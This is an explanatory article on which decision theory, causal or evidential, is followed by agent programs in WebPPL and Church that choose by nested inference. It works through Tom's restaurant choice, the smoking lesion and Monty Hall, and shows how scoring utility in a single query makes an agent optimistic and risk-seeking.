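# Which decision theory agent programs built from nested inference follow by default

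## What do these agent programs look like, and what are causal and evidential decision theory?

A probabilistic programming language lets a programmer write programs that make random choices, and then ask how probable each possible result is. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers use such languages to describe uncertain situations and agents. In Church and the later, related language WebPPL, the usual way to write an agent is to treat its choice as an inference from evidence. The program assumes that things turned out well and infers which action the agent probably took, and the result becomes the agent's choice.

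Philosophers have long disputed how to rank actions. Evidential decision theorists rank each action by how good it would be to learn that they had taken it, while causal decision theorists rank it by what it would bring about. The two rankings usually agree, but philosophers have devised a number of unusual cases in which they differ. An agent that reasons backwards from success to action looks evidential at first sight, but whether it is depends on the details of its code.

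### Random programs and queries

A random program can return a different value on each run. In WebPPL, a small language built on a subset of JavaScript, `flip(0.5)` returns true half the time. A program that calls `flip(0.5)` three times has eight possible runs, each with probability 1/8.

Both languages have an operator, called `query` in Church and `Infer` in WebPPL, that takes a random program and returns a probability distribution over the program's return values. Here, "a query" means one call to this operator in either language. The operator computes the probability of each value by adding up the probabilities of all runs that return it. It is useful because a programmer can place two kinds of statement inside the query, `condition` and `factor`.

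A `condition` statement discards every run in which some statement is false. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook whose examples run in the browser, illustrate it with three coins. In slightly compressed form:

```
var coins = Infer({ model() {
  var first = flip(0.5);
  var others = flip(0.5) + flip(0.5);
  condition(first + others === 2);
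  return first;
}});
```

Three of the eight runs contain exactly two heads, and the first coin is heads in two of those three. The query returns heads with probability 2/3, rather than the 1/2 it would return without the evidence, because it keeps only the runs that fit the evidence, not because anything influenced the coin.

*Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought* (Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, 2024) defines conditioning by a procedure called guess-and-check, which runs the program, keeps the result if the condition holds, and otherwise starts over. This can be too slow to use, so practical systems use faster algorithms, but guess-and-check still defines the correct answer.

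A `factor` statement can change the weights of runs without ruling any out. `factor(x)` adds x to the logarithm of a run's probability, which multiplies the run's weight by e^x. If `factor(first + others)` replaces the condition in the coin program, a run with three heads weighs e³, or about 20, times as much as a run with three tails. The first coin then comes up heads with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. Conditioning is the extreme case, in which a false statement adds minus infinity to the logarithm.

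The weights become probabilities only when the query rescales them to sum to one. This is why, according to WebPPL's documentation, a `factor` outside any query produces an error. The rescaling also means that only differences in score matter, so adding the same constant to every run's score doesn't change the probabilities.

### An agent that infers what to do

The simplest agent in the book is Tom, who wants pizza and cares about nothing else. An Italian restaurant serves pizza and a French one serves steak frites. A conventional program would look up the utility of each result and take the larger. Evans and colleagues show that a query can do the same job:

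```
var tom = Infer({ model() {
  var action = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
  condition(meal(action) === 'pizza');
  return action;
}});
```

The function `meal` is the world model, which describes how states, actions and outcomes depend on one another. `uniformDraw` supplies the action prior, the distribution from which the program draws actions before scoring them. Half the runs go to the French restaurant and fail the condition. The runs that meet it all go to the Italian one, so Tom goes there with certainty. A query like this one that draws an action, scores it and returns it is called a choice query, and this query is the agent.

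Someone who knew nothing about agents could read the same code as inferring where a man went from the fact that he ate pizza. This reading raises the question of evidential versus causal decision theory. The chapter's source file has a hidden comment about whether to address that question, right after the sentence explaining that Tom infers the action from the preferred consequence, but the visible text never discusses it.

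Hard conditioning works for Tom only because his actions have certain outcomes and his goal is either met or not. In the book's next example, he cares how good the meal is, and both restaurants have good and bad nights.

| Meal | Utility | Probability at the Italian | Probability at the French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −10 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Good | 6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Spectacular | 8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

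Conditioning on the best outcome would now mislead him. A spectacular meal is four times as likely at the Italian restaurant, so a choice query with the condition "the meal was spectacular" would return Italian with probability 0.8. But the Italian restaurant also serves a bad meal one night in five. On average it is the worse choice:

Italian: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2

French: 0.05 × (−10) + 0.9 × 6 + 0.05 × 8 = 5.3

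To make Tom respond to these averages, Evans and colleagues put a second query inside the first and replace `condition` with `factor`. With the names shortened and the starting state left out, the agent is:

```
var expectedUtility = function(action) {
  return expectation(Infer({ model() {
    return utility(transition(action));
  }}));
};

var agent = Infer({ model() {
  var action = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
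  factor(alpha * expectedUtility(action));
  return action;
}});
```

When a run of the choice query draws "french", the program passes that value to `expectedUtility`, which opens an inner query, the outcome query. The outcome query runs the world model (`transition`) with the French restaurant as the choice and collects the possible utilities, which are −10 with probability 0.05, 6 with probability 0.9, and 8 with probability 0.05. `expectation` computes their probability-weighted average, 5.3. Back in the choice query, `factor` adds alpha times 5.3 to the log-probability of the run.

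The outcome query finishes before the choice query scores an action, and it returns a single number, the average utility of that action. Each run of the choice query therefore contains an action and its average utility, but no particular dinner. An agent with this structure is a two-query agent. A programmer could instead draw one meal in the choice query and score the utility of that meal. This gives a one-query agent, which looks similar but has a different pattern of choice.

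Because the action prior is uniform, the chance that the two-query agent picks an action a depends only on the score:

C(a) ∝ exp(alpha · expected utility of a)

If the action prior were uneven, the right-hand side would also be multiplied by the prior probability of a. Economists and psychologists call the formula the softmax rule. At alpha = 1, the Italian restaurant gets weight e^3.2, about 24.5, and the French one gets e^5.3, about 200.3. The weights add up to 224.8, so Tom eats French with probability 200.3/224.8, or about 0.89.

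The number alpha controls how strictly choice follows expected utility. At zero, Tom is equally likely to pick either restaurant. At 2, he picks the French one about 98.5% of the time, and as alpha grows without limit, the probability that he takes the better option approaches 1. The noise is deliberate, because a main aim of the book is to infer people's preferences from their choices, and people don't reliably pick what is best for them. If the model assumed that people never made mistakes, it would assign zero probability to any bad choice.

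The pattern comes from several earlier works. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities, and planned by computing which actions were probable on the assumption that the agent reached its goal. In 2006 Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey recast planning with rewards as inference by turning rewards into the probability of one final yes-or-no reward. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012), in *Church*, wrote a version of that scheme as a short program. Unlike earlier formalisms, Church makes the query operator an ordinary procedure, so a query can sit inside another query, and they suggested using this to represent one agent reasoning about another. Stuhlmüller's doctoral thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs* (2015), gave the clearest statement of the idea, that a modeller can represent conditioning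 within a model as well as apply it to one. The textbook chapter *social cognition* has a small example, in which Sally presses button b on a vending machine that usually gives a cookie for b. An observer query, wrapped around Sally's choice query, infers from the press that she wanted a cookie, with probability 0.9. The family is called "planning as inference", but *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) points out that researchers have applied this name to several different computations, so it gives little information about how a given program chooses.

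### Evidential value and causal value

Evidential and causal decision theorists both hold that a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

The evidential answer is to use ordinary conditional probability. P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that the agent takes action a. Writing U(o) for the utility of the outcome, where "outcome" covers everything the agent cares about, including any pleasure or cost in the action itself:

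evidential value of a = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o

An example from Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows why someone would want probabilities that vary with the action. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing is worth −8. If she doesn't, passing is worth 5 and failing is worth −2, because she has had more fun. For either result, not studying is better by at least 4, but this comparison ignores that studying makes her more likely to pass. If she passes with probability 0.9 when she studies and 0.2 when she doesn't, then studying has value 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying has value 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

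Causal decision theorists accept that verdict, as long as her studying is what raises the odds. They worry that P(o | a) would be the same if studying had no effect and was only a sign that a student was going to pass anyway. Schwarz traces the difference to two ways of supposing that something is true, and illustrates them with the hypothesis that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this hypothesis to everything else we believe, including that Germany never used such weapons, we conclude that something prevented their use, perhaps sabotage. If we instead ask what would have happened if Germany had built them, we conclude that Hitler would probably have used them. Conditional probability captures the first way of supposing, but causal decision theorists want the second.

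The causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, gives a precise version of the second. A household barometer makes a good small case:

air pressure → barometer reading

air pressure → storm

Low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also tends to bring a storm, so the pressure is a common cause of both. A person who sees a low reading should expect a storm, since the reading is evidence about the pressure. If they instead open the case and push the needle down, its position no longer carries information about the pressure, so they have no new reason to expect a storm.

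Pushing the needle is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. This removes every arrow leading into the variable and keeps the arrows leading out of it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention as do(a), and P(o | do(a)) is the probability of o in the altered diagram. In the barometer case, P(storm | low reading) is higher than P(storm), while P(storm | do(low reading)) is equal to it. Goodman and colleagues describe the same operation for programs, which sets a function's input to the desired value and reruns everything downstream of it, leaving earlier steps unchanged.

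Causal decision theory uses this second probability:

causal value of a = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o

This is one of several formulations. Some philosophers state the theory in terms of counterfactuals, and others in terms of states of the world that the agent's action cannot affect. Schwarz cautions that the versions may not be equivalent. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) also uses Pearl's calculus, which suits programs well because a program already specifies which quantities depend on which.

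The two values are equal whenever an action carries information about the outcome only through what it causes. If no common cause links the student's diligence to her exam result, then P(pass | study) equals P(pass | do(study)) and the theories agree. The values can differ when the action and the outcome share a common cause.

### The smoking lesion

The standard example comes from a false claim that tobacco companies promoted as public relations in the 1950s, when it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than other people. They claimed that smoking is harmless and that a genetic condition makes people both want to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Philosophers kept the story as a thought experiment, usually with a "lesion" in place of the gene, and ask what a person who believed it should do.

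Schwarz attaches numbers to the story: cancer costs 10 units of utility, smoking adds 1, and cancer has probability 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. A causal calculation also needs to know how common the lesion is. So let it be present with probability 0.5, let it always cause cancer, and let nothing else cause cancer. People with the lesion smoke with probability 0.8 and people without it with probability 0.2. These figures reproduce Schwarz's conditional probabilities exactly. The diagram has the shape of the barometer's:

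lesion → smoking

lesion → cancer

Utility depends on smoking and on cancer, and no arrow runs from smoking to cancer.

In a group of 1,000 people, 500 would have the lesion, of whom 400 would smoke and 100 would abstain. Of the 500 without it, 100 would smoke and 400 would abstain. So 400 of the 500 smokers would get cancer, compared with 100 of the 500 abstainers.

The evidential value of smoking uses the smokers' cancer rate:

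0.8 × (−10 + 1) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

The evidential value of abstaining uses the abstainers' rate:

0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

An evidential decision theorist who takes these probabilities at face value abstains.

For the causal values, cut the arrow from the lesion to smoking. Setting someone's smoking from outside tells us nothing about their lesion, so the probability of cancer is 0.5 whatever they do:

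smoking: 0.5 × (−10 + 1) + 0.5 × 1 = −4

abstaining: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

A causal decision theorist smokes.

| | Smoke | Abstain | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential value | −7 | −2 | Abstain |
| Causal value | −4 | −5 | Smoke |

Causal decision theory recommends smoking however common the lesion is. If the lesion has probability p, smoking is worth 1 − 10p and abstaining is worth −10p, so smoking is always better by exactly 1. Evidential decision theory recommends abstaining whenever the cancer rate among smokers exceeds the rate among abstainers by more than 0.1, because smoking is then strong enough evidence of cancer to outweigh its pleasure. Here the gap is 0.6, so abstaining is better by 5. Agent programs following the two theories would therefore behave visibly differently, provided the programmer had included the lesion in the world model and preserved its link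 to smoking.

Most people side with the causal theorist in this case. Abstaining has no effect on the lesion, so the agent would give up a pleasure only to avoid a piece of bad news. Knowing that real cigarettes do cause cancer may distort people's intuitions, though. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) raises this difficulty and instead uses a parasite, toxoplasma, that in the story makes people both fond of cats and ill. This version has the same structure and leads to the same disagreement.

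One argument for evidential decision theory is that it relies on conditional probability, which is far better understood than causation. Some philosophers have wanted to drop causation from serious theory. Another argument is that, on a standard account of desirability, an action's evidential value is its desirability, so causal decision theorists have to hold that a rational agent will sometimes take the less desirable of two options.

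Evidential theorists also have a reply to the lesion case, called the tickle defence. The lesion works by causing a desire to smoke, and people can usually notice their desires. Suppose an agent feels the craving and concludes that she has the lesion with probability q. If the lesion affects smoking only through the craving, her choice gives her no further information about the lesion, and her probability of cancer is q whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth 1 − 10q to her and abstaining −10q, so the evidential theorist now smokes as well. The reply seems sound for such an agent, but it changes the numbers in the original case. The values −7 and −2 hold for an agent whose choice still gives evidence about the lesion after she has taken account of everything she can feel.

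## Which theory does the standard program follow when nothing else is correlated with the action?

Causal and evidential decision theory both give Tom an expected utility of 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French one, so we can't tell from his choice which theory his program follows. The values match because the program draws his action independently of everything else, including how well either kitchen is cooking that night, and because nothing in the world model filters the runs by where he went. Both theories assign the same expected utilities in any agent program with those two features.

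### Supposing an action by argument and by condition

To find out what would happen if Tom ate Italian, a programmer has to write code that supposes he does. The code can pass `'italian'` to the simulator as an argument. Or it can draw an action, simulate the meal, and discard every run in which Tom went somewhere else.

```
var byArgument = function(a) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    return transition(a);
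  }});
};

var byCondition = function(a) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var action = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
    var meal = transition(action);
    condition(action === a);
    return meal;
  }});
};
```

In 1,000 typical runs with `'italian'`, `byArgument` sends Tom to the Italian restaurant every time, and he gets 200 bad meals, 600 good ones and 200 spectacular ones. In the same number of runs, `byCondition` sends him there only 500 times, where he gets 100 bad meals, 300 good ones and 100 spectacular ones, and it discards the other 500 runs. Both functions return probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

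`byCondition` computes P(o | a) by definition. The two-query agent passes the action as an argument instead of conditioning on it. This looks like do(a) because the value comes from outside and replaces whatever would have produced it. Whether it is do(a) depends on what it means to intervene on a program.

### In what sense a program is a causal model

*Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs* uses an invented language without ordinary function calls to illustrate that calling a function amounts to intervening on its input. A program in this language is a list of definitions, such as x = 4, linear = 2x + 3 and result = x² + linear, which together make the result 27. To use the list as a function, one applies do() with x = 2, which changes the result to 11.

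*From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard, 2017) defines intervention for any program. An intervention sets chosen variables to chosen values at the start, then runs the original instructions while ignoring any attempt to overwrite those variables. This definition also lets us read a causal diagram off the code. X is a direct cause of Y if changing X, with every other variable except Y held fixed, changes Y or the probabilities of its values. In Tom's program, changing the restaurant changes the probabilities of the meals, but changing the meal doesn't change the restaurant, so the arrow runs from restaurant to meal. The arrows are easy to see in a program this short, but Icard proves that no procedure can decide for every program whether a given arrow exists.

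Programs can respond to interventions differently from the systems of equations that Pearl uses. In Icard's example, Bea and Cam each want to help their neighbour Alf if he is in trouble, but not if the other is already helping. Each checks once, sees nobody there, and sets off without checking again. If we set "Alf is in trouble", both help. If we also set "Bea is helping" from the start, Cam stays at home. This can't happen with Pearl's equations, because fixing Bea's help at the value it would have had anyway leaves the solution unchanged. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, regard the extra flexibility of programs as an advantage, partly because people often have to reason about programs whose inner order of events they don't know.

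The difference causes no problem in Tom's case. His program selects a restaurant before any other line uses the value, so setting it at the start doesn't interfere with the rest of the program. Passing `'italian'` to `transition` is an intervention in Icard's sense.

### Why the two ways agree

The proof depends on two conditions. The program must draw the action from a source that depends on nothing else, and no `condition` or `factor` statement in the world model may mention the action or anything it affects. Statements about other evidence are allowed.

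Let r be the results of all the random draws in the world model except the draw of the action a. Once a and r are fixed, no randomness remains, so the outcome is a function of them, o = f(a, r). *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) uses the same method to define counterfactuals for random programs, by fixing an infinite tape of coin flips and treating the rest as a deterministic program.

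Suppose the world model also conditions on evidence E, such as a review Tom read that morning. E doesn't involve the action or its effects, so whether a run satisfies E depends only on r.

When the programmer passes a as an argument, the query draws r with probability P(r), discards the runs that fail E, and rescales. A surviving r then has probability

P(r) / P(E)

When the program draws the action instead, let q(a) be the probability that the action prior gives to a. The draw is independent of r, so a run with action a and draws r has probability q(a) · P(r). The query discards runs with other actions and runs that fail E. The survivors have total probability q(a) · P(E), and rescaling gives each r the probability

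q(a) · P(r) / (q(a) · P(E)) = P(r) / P(E)

The q(a) cancels. Both programs therefore have the same distribution over r and apply the same function f to it, so they return the same distribution over outcomes:

P(o | a) = P(o | do(a))

Multiplying each side by U(o) and summing over the outcomes shows that the evidential value of a equals its causal value.

The factor cancels only if the action is drawn independently. If a hidden cause influenced the action, the factor would be q(a | r), which varies with r and doesn't cancel. The evidence also must not mention the action, because a statement that did could keep different values of r for different actions, even in a program that passed the action as an argument.

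The action prior doesn't have to be uniform. If Tom drew "italian" nine times in ten, the expected utilities would still be 3.2 and 5.3. But every action must have a nonzero prior, because an agent can't condition on an action its model gives zero probability. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* states this requirement explicitly. It doesn't apply to a program that passes the action as an argument.

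The result holds under a weaker condition than independence, as a race between a tortoise and a hare in Icard's paper illustrates. The tortoise starts at 1 and moves one place per step. The hare starts at 0 and at each step has a 1/4 chance of jumping between one and seven places. The chance that the hare has caught up after two steps is about 0.36. If we condition on the hare being at 1 after the first step, it needs a jump of at least two places, so the chance is 1/4 × 6/7, or about 0.21. Setting its position to 1 by intervention gives the same chance. The hare's first jump causes its position after one step, but affects the rest of the race only through that position. Icard says that conditioning on a "causally upstream" variable is the same as intervening on it. That is true here, but it would fail if the upstream variable and its effect also shared a common cause.

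### Conditioning doesn't make the agent evidential

The book describes the agent as inferring its action from the preferred outcome. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), a mathematical treatment of decision problems, states the evidential theorist's question in similar terms: "Which action is evidence for the best possible outcome?" This similarity may make it seem that the agent must be evidential because it chooses by conditioning.

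The full hidden comment reads "address evidential vs causal decision theory?" This wording comes from a June 2018 copy of the chapter's source file, preserved in a dataset by StampyAI, a project that answers questions about AI safety. The comment shows that somebody working on the book saw the issue, but not what they thought the answer was. Leaving the question out caused no problems, at least for the chapter's own examples.

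The theories differ over the probabilities used to calculate expected utility. In the two-query agent, those probabilities come from the outcome query, which takes the action as an argument and finishes before the choice query scores anything. The argument from conditioning is therefore wrong about where the theories differ. Evans and colleagues also give a version that passes the same `expectedUtility` function to `argMax`, which returns the action with the largest value. This agent doesn't condition on anything when it chooses, but it gives each restaurant the same expected utility as the two-query agent does.

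Even the simplest Tom, who conditions directly on getting pizza, isn't distinctively evidential. By Bayes' theorem,

P(a | pizza) ∝ q(a) · P(pizza | a)

and P(pizza | a) equals P(pizza | do(a)) whenever the two conditions hold. The query reasons backwards from the meal to the restaurant, but the probability it reverses is also the causal one.

### Forward simulation doesn't make it causal

Passing an action to the program is an intervention on the program, but it is an intervention in the world only if the program's causal arrows match the world's. The rival view, that the program must follow causal decision theory because it sets an action and simulates what happens next, is therefore closer to the truth but not fully right.

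*Decision Making via Graphical Models*, a book chapter on causal knowledge in human choice, has an example that brings this out. The probability that someone is over fifty given that they have grey hair isn't the probability that they will be over fifty if they dye their hair grey. Suppose a programmer nevertheless fills in the transition function from a survey in which 60% of grey-haired people and 10% of everybody else are over fifty. The agent has no other information about its age, would gain 5 units from a discount for the over-fifties, and would pay 1 for the dye. The program simulates forward and computes

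dye: 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2

no dye: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The program buys the dye because the programmer has written a correlation as though it were an effect. A causal decision theorist would not buy it, since dye doesn't make anyone older. Both conditions of the proof still hold inside the program, and its P(o | a) and P(o | do(a)) are equal.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* shows that any world model with several hidden states can be rewritten with a single hidden state without changing the probability of anything the agent can observe. An evidential agent that looks only at its next action behaves the same in both models. A causal agent may behave differently, because with only one hidden state its values must equal the evidential ones. The modeller therefore has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and the paper describes the general principle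 for doing so as an open question.

The same paper describes an older theory, by the statistician Leonard Savage, that fits the standard program better. In Savage's theory, a decision problem includes a function that takes an action and returns a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent uses those probabilities to pick the action with the highest expected utility, and the theory doesn't specify where the function comes from. The agent is causal if the modeller fills the function with P(o | do(a)) and evidential if the modeller uses P(o | a). `transition` is such a function, so the two-query agent follows Savage's theory, and the probabilities in its table determine whether it is also causal or evidential.

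When the two conditions hold and the table is causally accurate, no record of choices could separate the theories, even for a softmax agent, whose choice frequencies reveal the differences between its values as well as their order. An agent that always takes the best action makes the same choices under each theory as long as the theories agree on which action is best, even if they assign different values. Manning's textbook chapter *Causal decisions and reinforcement learning* devotes a section to this deceptive agreement, which seems to be common. *Decision Making via Graphical Models* describes a 2010 simulation study by Meder and colleagues of a rule that picks, from the possible causes of a goal, the one with the highest observed P(goal | cause). The rule ignores common causes, but it came close to optimal because correcting for them usually changed the estimated values but not their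 order.

### Monty Hall

The chapter's final exercise is a good check because it adds evidence to the world model. A car is hidden behind one of three doors, and Alice picks a door. Monty, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers her the chance to switch.

*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) presents the Monty Hall puzzle as a four-line program. The player has chosen the middle door. The program places the car at random, works out which door Monty opens, conditions on his opening the left one, and returns the position of the car.

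| Car | Monty opens | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 1/3 | No |
| Middle | Left | 1/6 | Yes |
| Middle | Right | 1/6 | No |
| Right | Left | 1/3 | Yes |

After rescaling, the car is behind the middle door with probability 1/3 and behind the right door with probability 2/3. If the car is worth 10, as the exercise suggests, the expected value is 6.67 for switching and 3.33 for staying.

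Now let the program draw "switch" or "stay" at random. Monty has already opened his door, so the evidence doesn't depend on this draw, and the draw has no connection with the car. Conditioning on "switch" and passing it as an argument both leave the car on the right with probability 2/3. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* reports the same verdict, that both theories tell the player to change doors. The agent in the book's exercise, which in effect has alpha = 1, switches with probability of about 0.97. (Alice's first pick would be another matter, since Monty's door depends on it.)

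Di Lavore and colleagues also work through a variant in which the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens the left door, revealing a goat. The car is then equally likely to be behind either remaining door, so both actions are worth 5. Switching no longer has an advantage because the door was opened by accident, and the two theories still agree.

### What a built-in do operator adds

In WebPPL, a programmer intervenes by hand, by writing the world model as a function of the action. Some other languages have an operator for intervening on a finished model, such as `pyro.poutine.do` in Pyro, a probabilistic language built on Python. Basis' *Design Notes* illustrate it with a model of two numbers, x and y. Running the model inside a block headed `with pyro.poutine.do({"x": 10})` sets x to 10 without changing the model's code.

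The model draws x from a bell curve centred on 0, then y from a bell curve centred on x. The intervention do(x = 10) centres y on 10. Conditioning on x = 10 would have the same effect on y, since x, like Tom's action, comes from an independent source. But conditioning on y = 10 moves the centre of x to 5, because a high y is evidence of a high x, while do(y = 10) leaves x centred on 0.

Basis, which develops ChiRho, a library that extends Pyro, considers this operator too limited to be convenient for most causal problems. ChiRho instead lets a programmer intervene on a value at any point inside the model.

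Such tools are most useful for questions that need both observation and intervention. In one run of Icard's race, the hare jumps one place, then stays put, then jumps three and catches the tortoise. Would it have caught up by the fourth step if it had not made the first jump? To answer, we condition on the run, which fixes the hare's jumps at the second and third steps, then set its first position to 0 and rerun the race. The hare now reaches 3 at the third step, when the tortoise is at 4. To catch up at the fourth step, it must jump at least two places, which has probability 3/14. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026), a paper on a probabilistic language based on logic, describes an earlier construction for such questions. This construction makes two copies of the program, applies the evidence to one and the intervention to the other,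 and then runs an ordinary conditional query on the pair.

A `do` operator would change nothing for an agent like Tom, since passing the action as an argument, conditioning on it and intervening on it all give 5.3 for the French restaurant. The operator becomes useful when the action has causes in the world model. The programmer can then write either agent from the same model by changing one line of the outcome query, using `do` for the causal agent and `condition` for the evidential one.

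## What changes when utility is scored in the same query as the chance events?

The one-query agent does without the outcome query. It draws a single meal inside the choice query and scores that meal:

```
var agent = Infer({ model() {
  var action = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
  var meal = transition(action);
  factor(alpha * utility(meal));
  return action;
}});
```

This program has the same world model, action prior and utilities as the two-query agent, and a programmer could easily write one while meaning to write the other. But at alpha = 1, the two-query agent picks the French restaurant with probability 0.89, while this one picks the Italian restaurant with probability 0.62.

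### The one-query rule

Consider a run in which Tom goes to restaurant a and gets meal o. Its weight is the prior probability of a, times P(o | a), times exp(alpha · U(o)). The program returns only the action, so the query adds up the weights of all runs with the same action:

C(a) ∝ prior(a) · Σ P(o | a) · exp(alpha · U(o)) = prior(a) · E[exp(alpha · u) | a]

Here u is the utility of the outcome, and E[… | a] is the probability-weighted average given a. The two-query rule in the same notation is:

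C(a) ∝ prior(a) · exp(alpha · E[u | a])

The two-query agent averages the utilities and then exponentiates, while the one-query agent exponentiates each utility and then averages. With Tom's numbers and alpha = 1, the one-query weights are:

Italian: 0.2 × e^−10 + 0.6 × e^6 + 0.2 × e^8 ≈ 0 + 242 + 596 = 838

French: 0.05 × e^−10 + 0.9 × e^6 + 0.05 × e^8 ≈ 0 + 363 + 149 = 512

The Italian restaurant's share is 838/1,350, or about 0.62. A spectacular meal is only 2 units better than a good one, but it gets e² (about 7.4) times the weight. A bad meal gets almost no weight, and since weights can't go below zero, making it worse hardly changes the shares. Suppose a bad meal meant severe food poisoning, with a utility of −1,000. The expected utilities would fall to −194.8 for the Italian restaurant and −44.2 for the French one. The two-query agent would then practically never eat Italian, but the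 one-query weights would still be 838 and 512.

### Luck on the agent's side

A query that favours high utility favours everything in a run that helped to produce it. That includes the choice of restaurant, which is up to Tom, and the kitchen's form that night, which isn't. Among the runs that go to the Italian restaurant, the scoring changes the meals as follows:

| Meal at the Italian | Probability in the world model | Probability after scoring |
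|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.00000001 |
| Good | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Spectacular | 0.2 | 0.71 |

When utility is scored in the same query as the chance events, the program chooses as if those events were more likely to go its way than they are. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) calls this "optimistic inference" and describes it as a known problem for planning as inference. If the program draws a hidden cause or another agent's prediction in the same query, the scoring shifts the probabilities of those too.

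Programmers sometimes end up scoring utility in the same query as the chance events because they are trying to save computation, since a query inside another query is slow to run. In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) criticise an earlier program for a chase through city streets, which replaced the inner query with a single sample from it. They show the effect in a smaller case, where Bob goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time, and Alice gains 1 if she avoids him and 0 if she doesn't. She should always go to the second bar, for an expected reward of 0.55. The single-sample program instead sends her there with probability 0.55 and computes an expected reward of 1, because it lets her choose a bar as though she knew where Bob was. If she went to the second bar with probability 0.55 without knowing where Bob was, she would avoid him only 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 =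 50.5% of the time.

The program reasons from good news, but it differs from evidential decision theory, which conditions on the action alone. Given that Tom eats Italian, evidential decision theory leaves the probability of a spectacular meal at 0.2 rather than raising it to 0.71. Because P(o | a) equals P(o | do(a)) here, evidential and causal decision theory both recommend the French restaurant. Substituting P(o | do(a)) into the one-query rule still gives 838 and 512, so the program's disagreement with both theories has nothing to do with causation.

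### A taste for risk

The one-query agent ranks actions by the expectation of exp(alpha · u). This function curves upwards, so a gain above the average adds more than an equal loss takes away, and the agent prefers a gamble to its average for certain. To put the ranking on the original scale, take the logarithm of the weight and divide by alpha. At alpha = 1 the Italian restaurant is then worth 6.73 and the French one 6.24. When alpha is small, the value is roughly

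E[u | a] + (alpha/2) · Var(u | a)

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The Italian restaurant has a variance of 44.2 and the French one 12.5, so Italian gets the larger bonus for being unpredictable.

The program could be a fair model of someone who likes to gamble. If Tom valued the three meals at about 0, 403 and 2,981, both evidential and causal decision theorists would tell him to eat Italian. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, points out that researchers on risk-sensitive control deliberately use exponential objectives of this kind to change how an agent responds to uncertainty. This is a problem when a programmer means −10, 6 and 8 as ordinary utilities, because the program still models a gambler.

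In the one-query agent, alpha sets the appetite for risk as well as the strictness of choice:

| alpha | Two-query agent: probability of French | One-query agent: probability of French |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.24 |
| Without limit | 1 | 0.20 |

When alpha is below about 0.35, the one-query agent slightly favors the better restaurant, the French one, but its probability of eating there never reaches 0.53. As alpha grows, only the spectacular meals count, and the agent's probability of choosing Italian approaches 0.8, the same as in the query that conditions on a spectacular meal. Raising alpha usually makes a softmax agent more rational, but here it makes the choice worse. Alpha can't make the agent cautious either, since a negative value would make it seek out bad meals.

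### Certain outcomes and two-valued outcomes

The optimism disappears when every action has a certain outcome. If action a always gives utility u(a), there is nothing to average, and both rules reduce to prior(a) · exp(alpha · u(a)). Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, makes the same point for longer plans, where exact inference gives the ordinary rule for adding up future rewards if the dynamics are deterministic and an optimistic rule if they are random.

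The ranking of actions also stays the same when utility has only two possible values. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an action that succeeds with probability p gets the one-query weight 1 + p(e^alpha − 1). This rises with p, as expected utility does, so the agent still favours the right action and only its choice probabilities differ. Tolpin compares the two formulas at alpha = 1. For success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent picks the better action with probability 0.690 under two queries and 0.685 under one, a difference that would be hard to see in data.

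This may explain why teaching examples haven't exposed the problem. Sally at the vending machine is a one-query agent, since her program draws a button and a snack together and keeps the runs with a cookie. Only two snacks are possible and she wants one of them, so she favours the right button. *social cognition* and *Inference about inference*, a chapter with the same example in Church, both describe her choice as softmax-optimal. That holds if a button's utility is the logarithm of its chance of giving a cookie, but her choice isn't softmax over expected utility in general. With three buttons that give a cookie with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, Sally would press them in the ratio 9:5:1. Under softmax over expected utility, the ratio of the first to the second would equal that of the second to the third, because the probabilities are evenly spaced.

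### Success in proportion to utility

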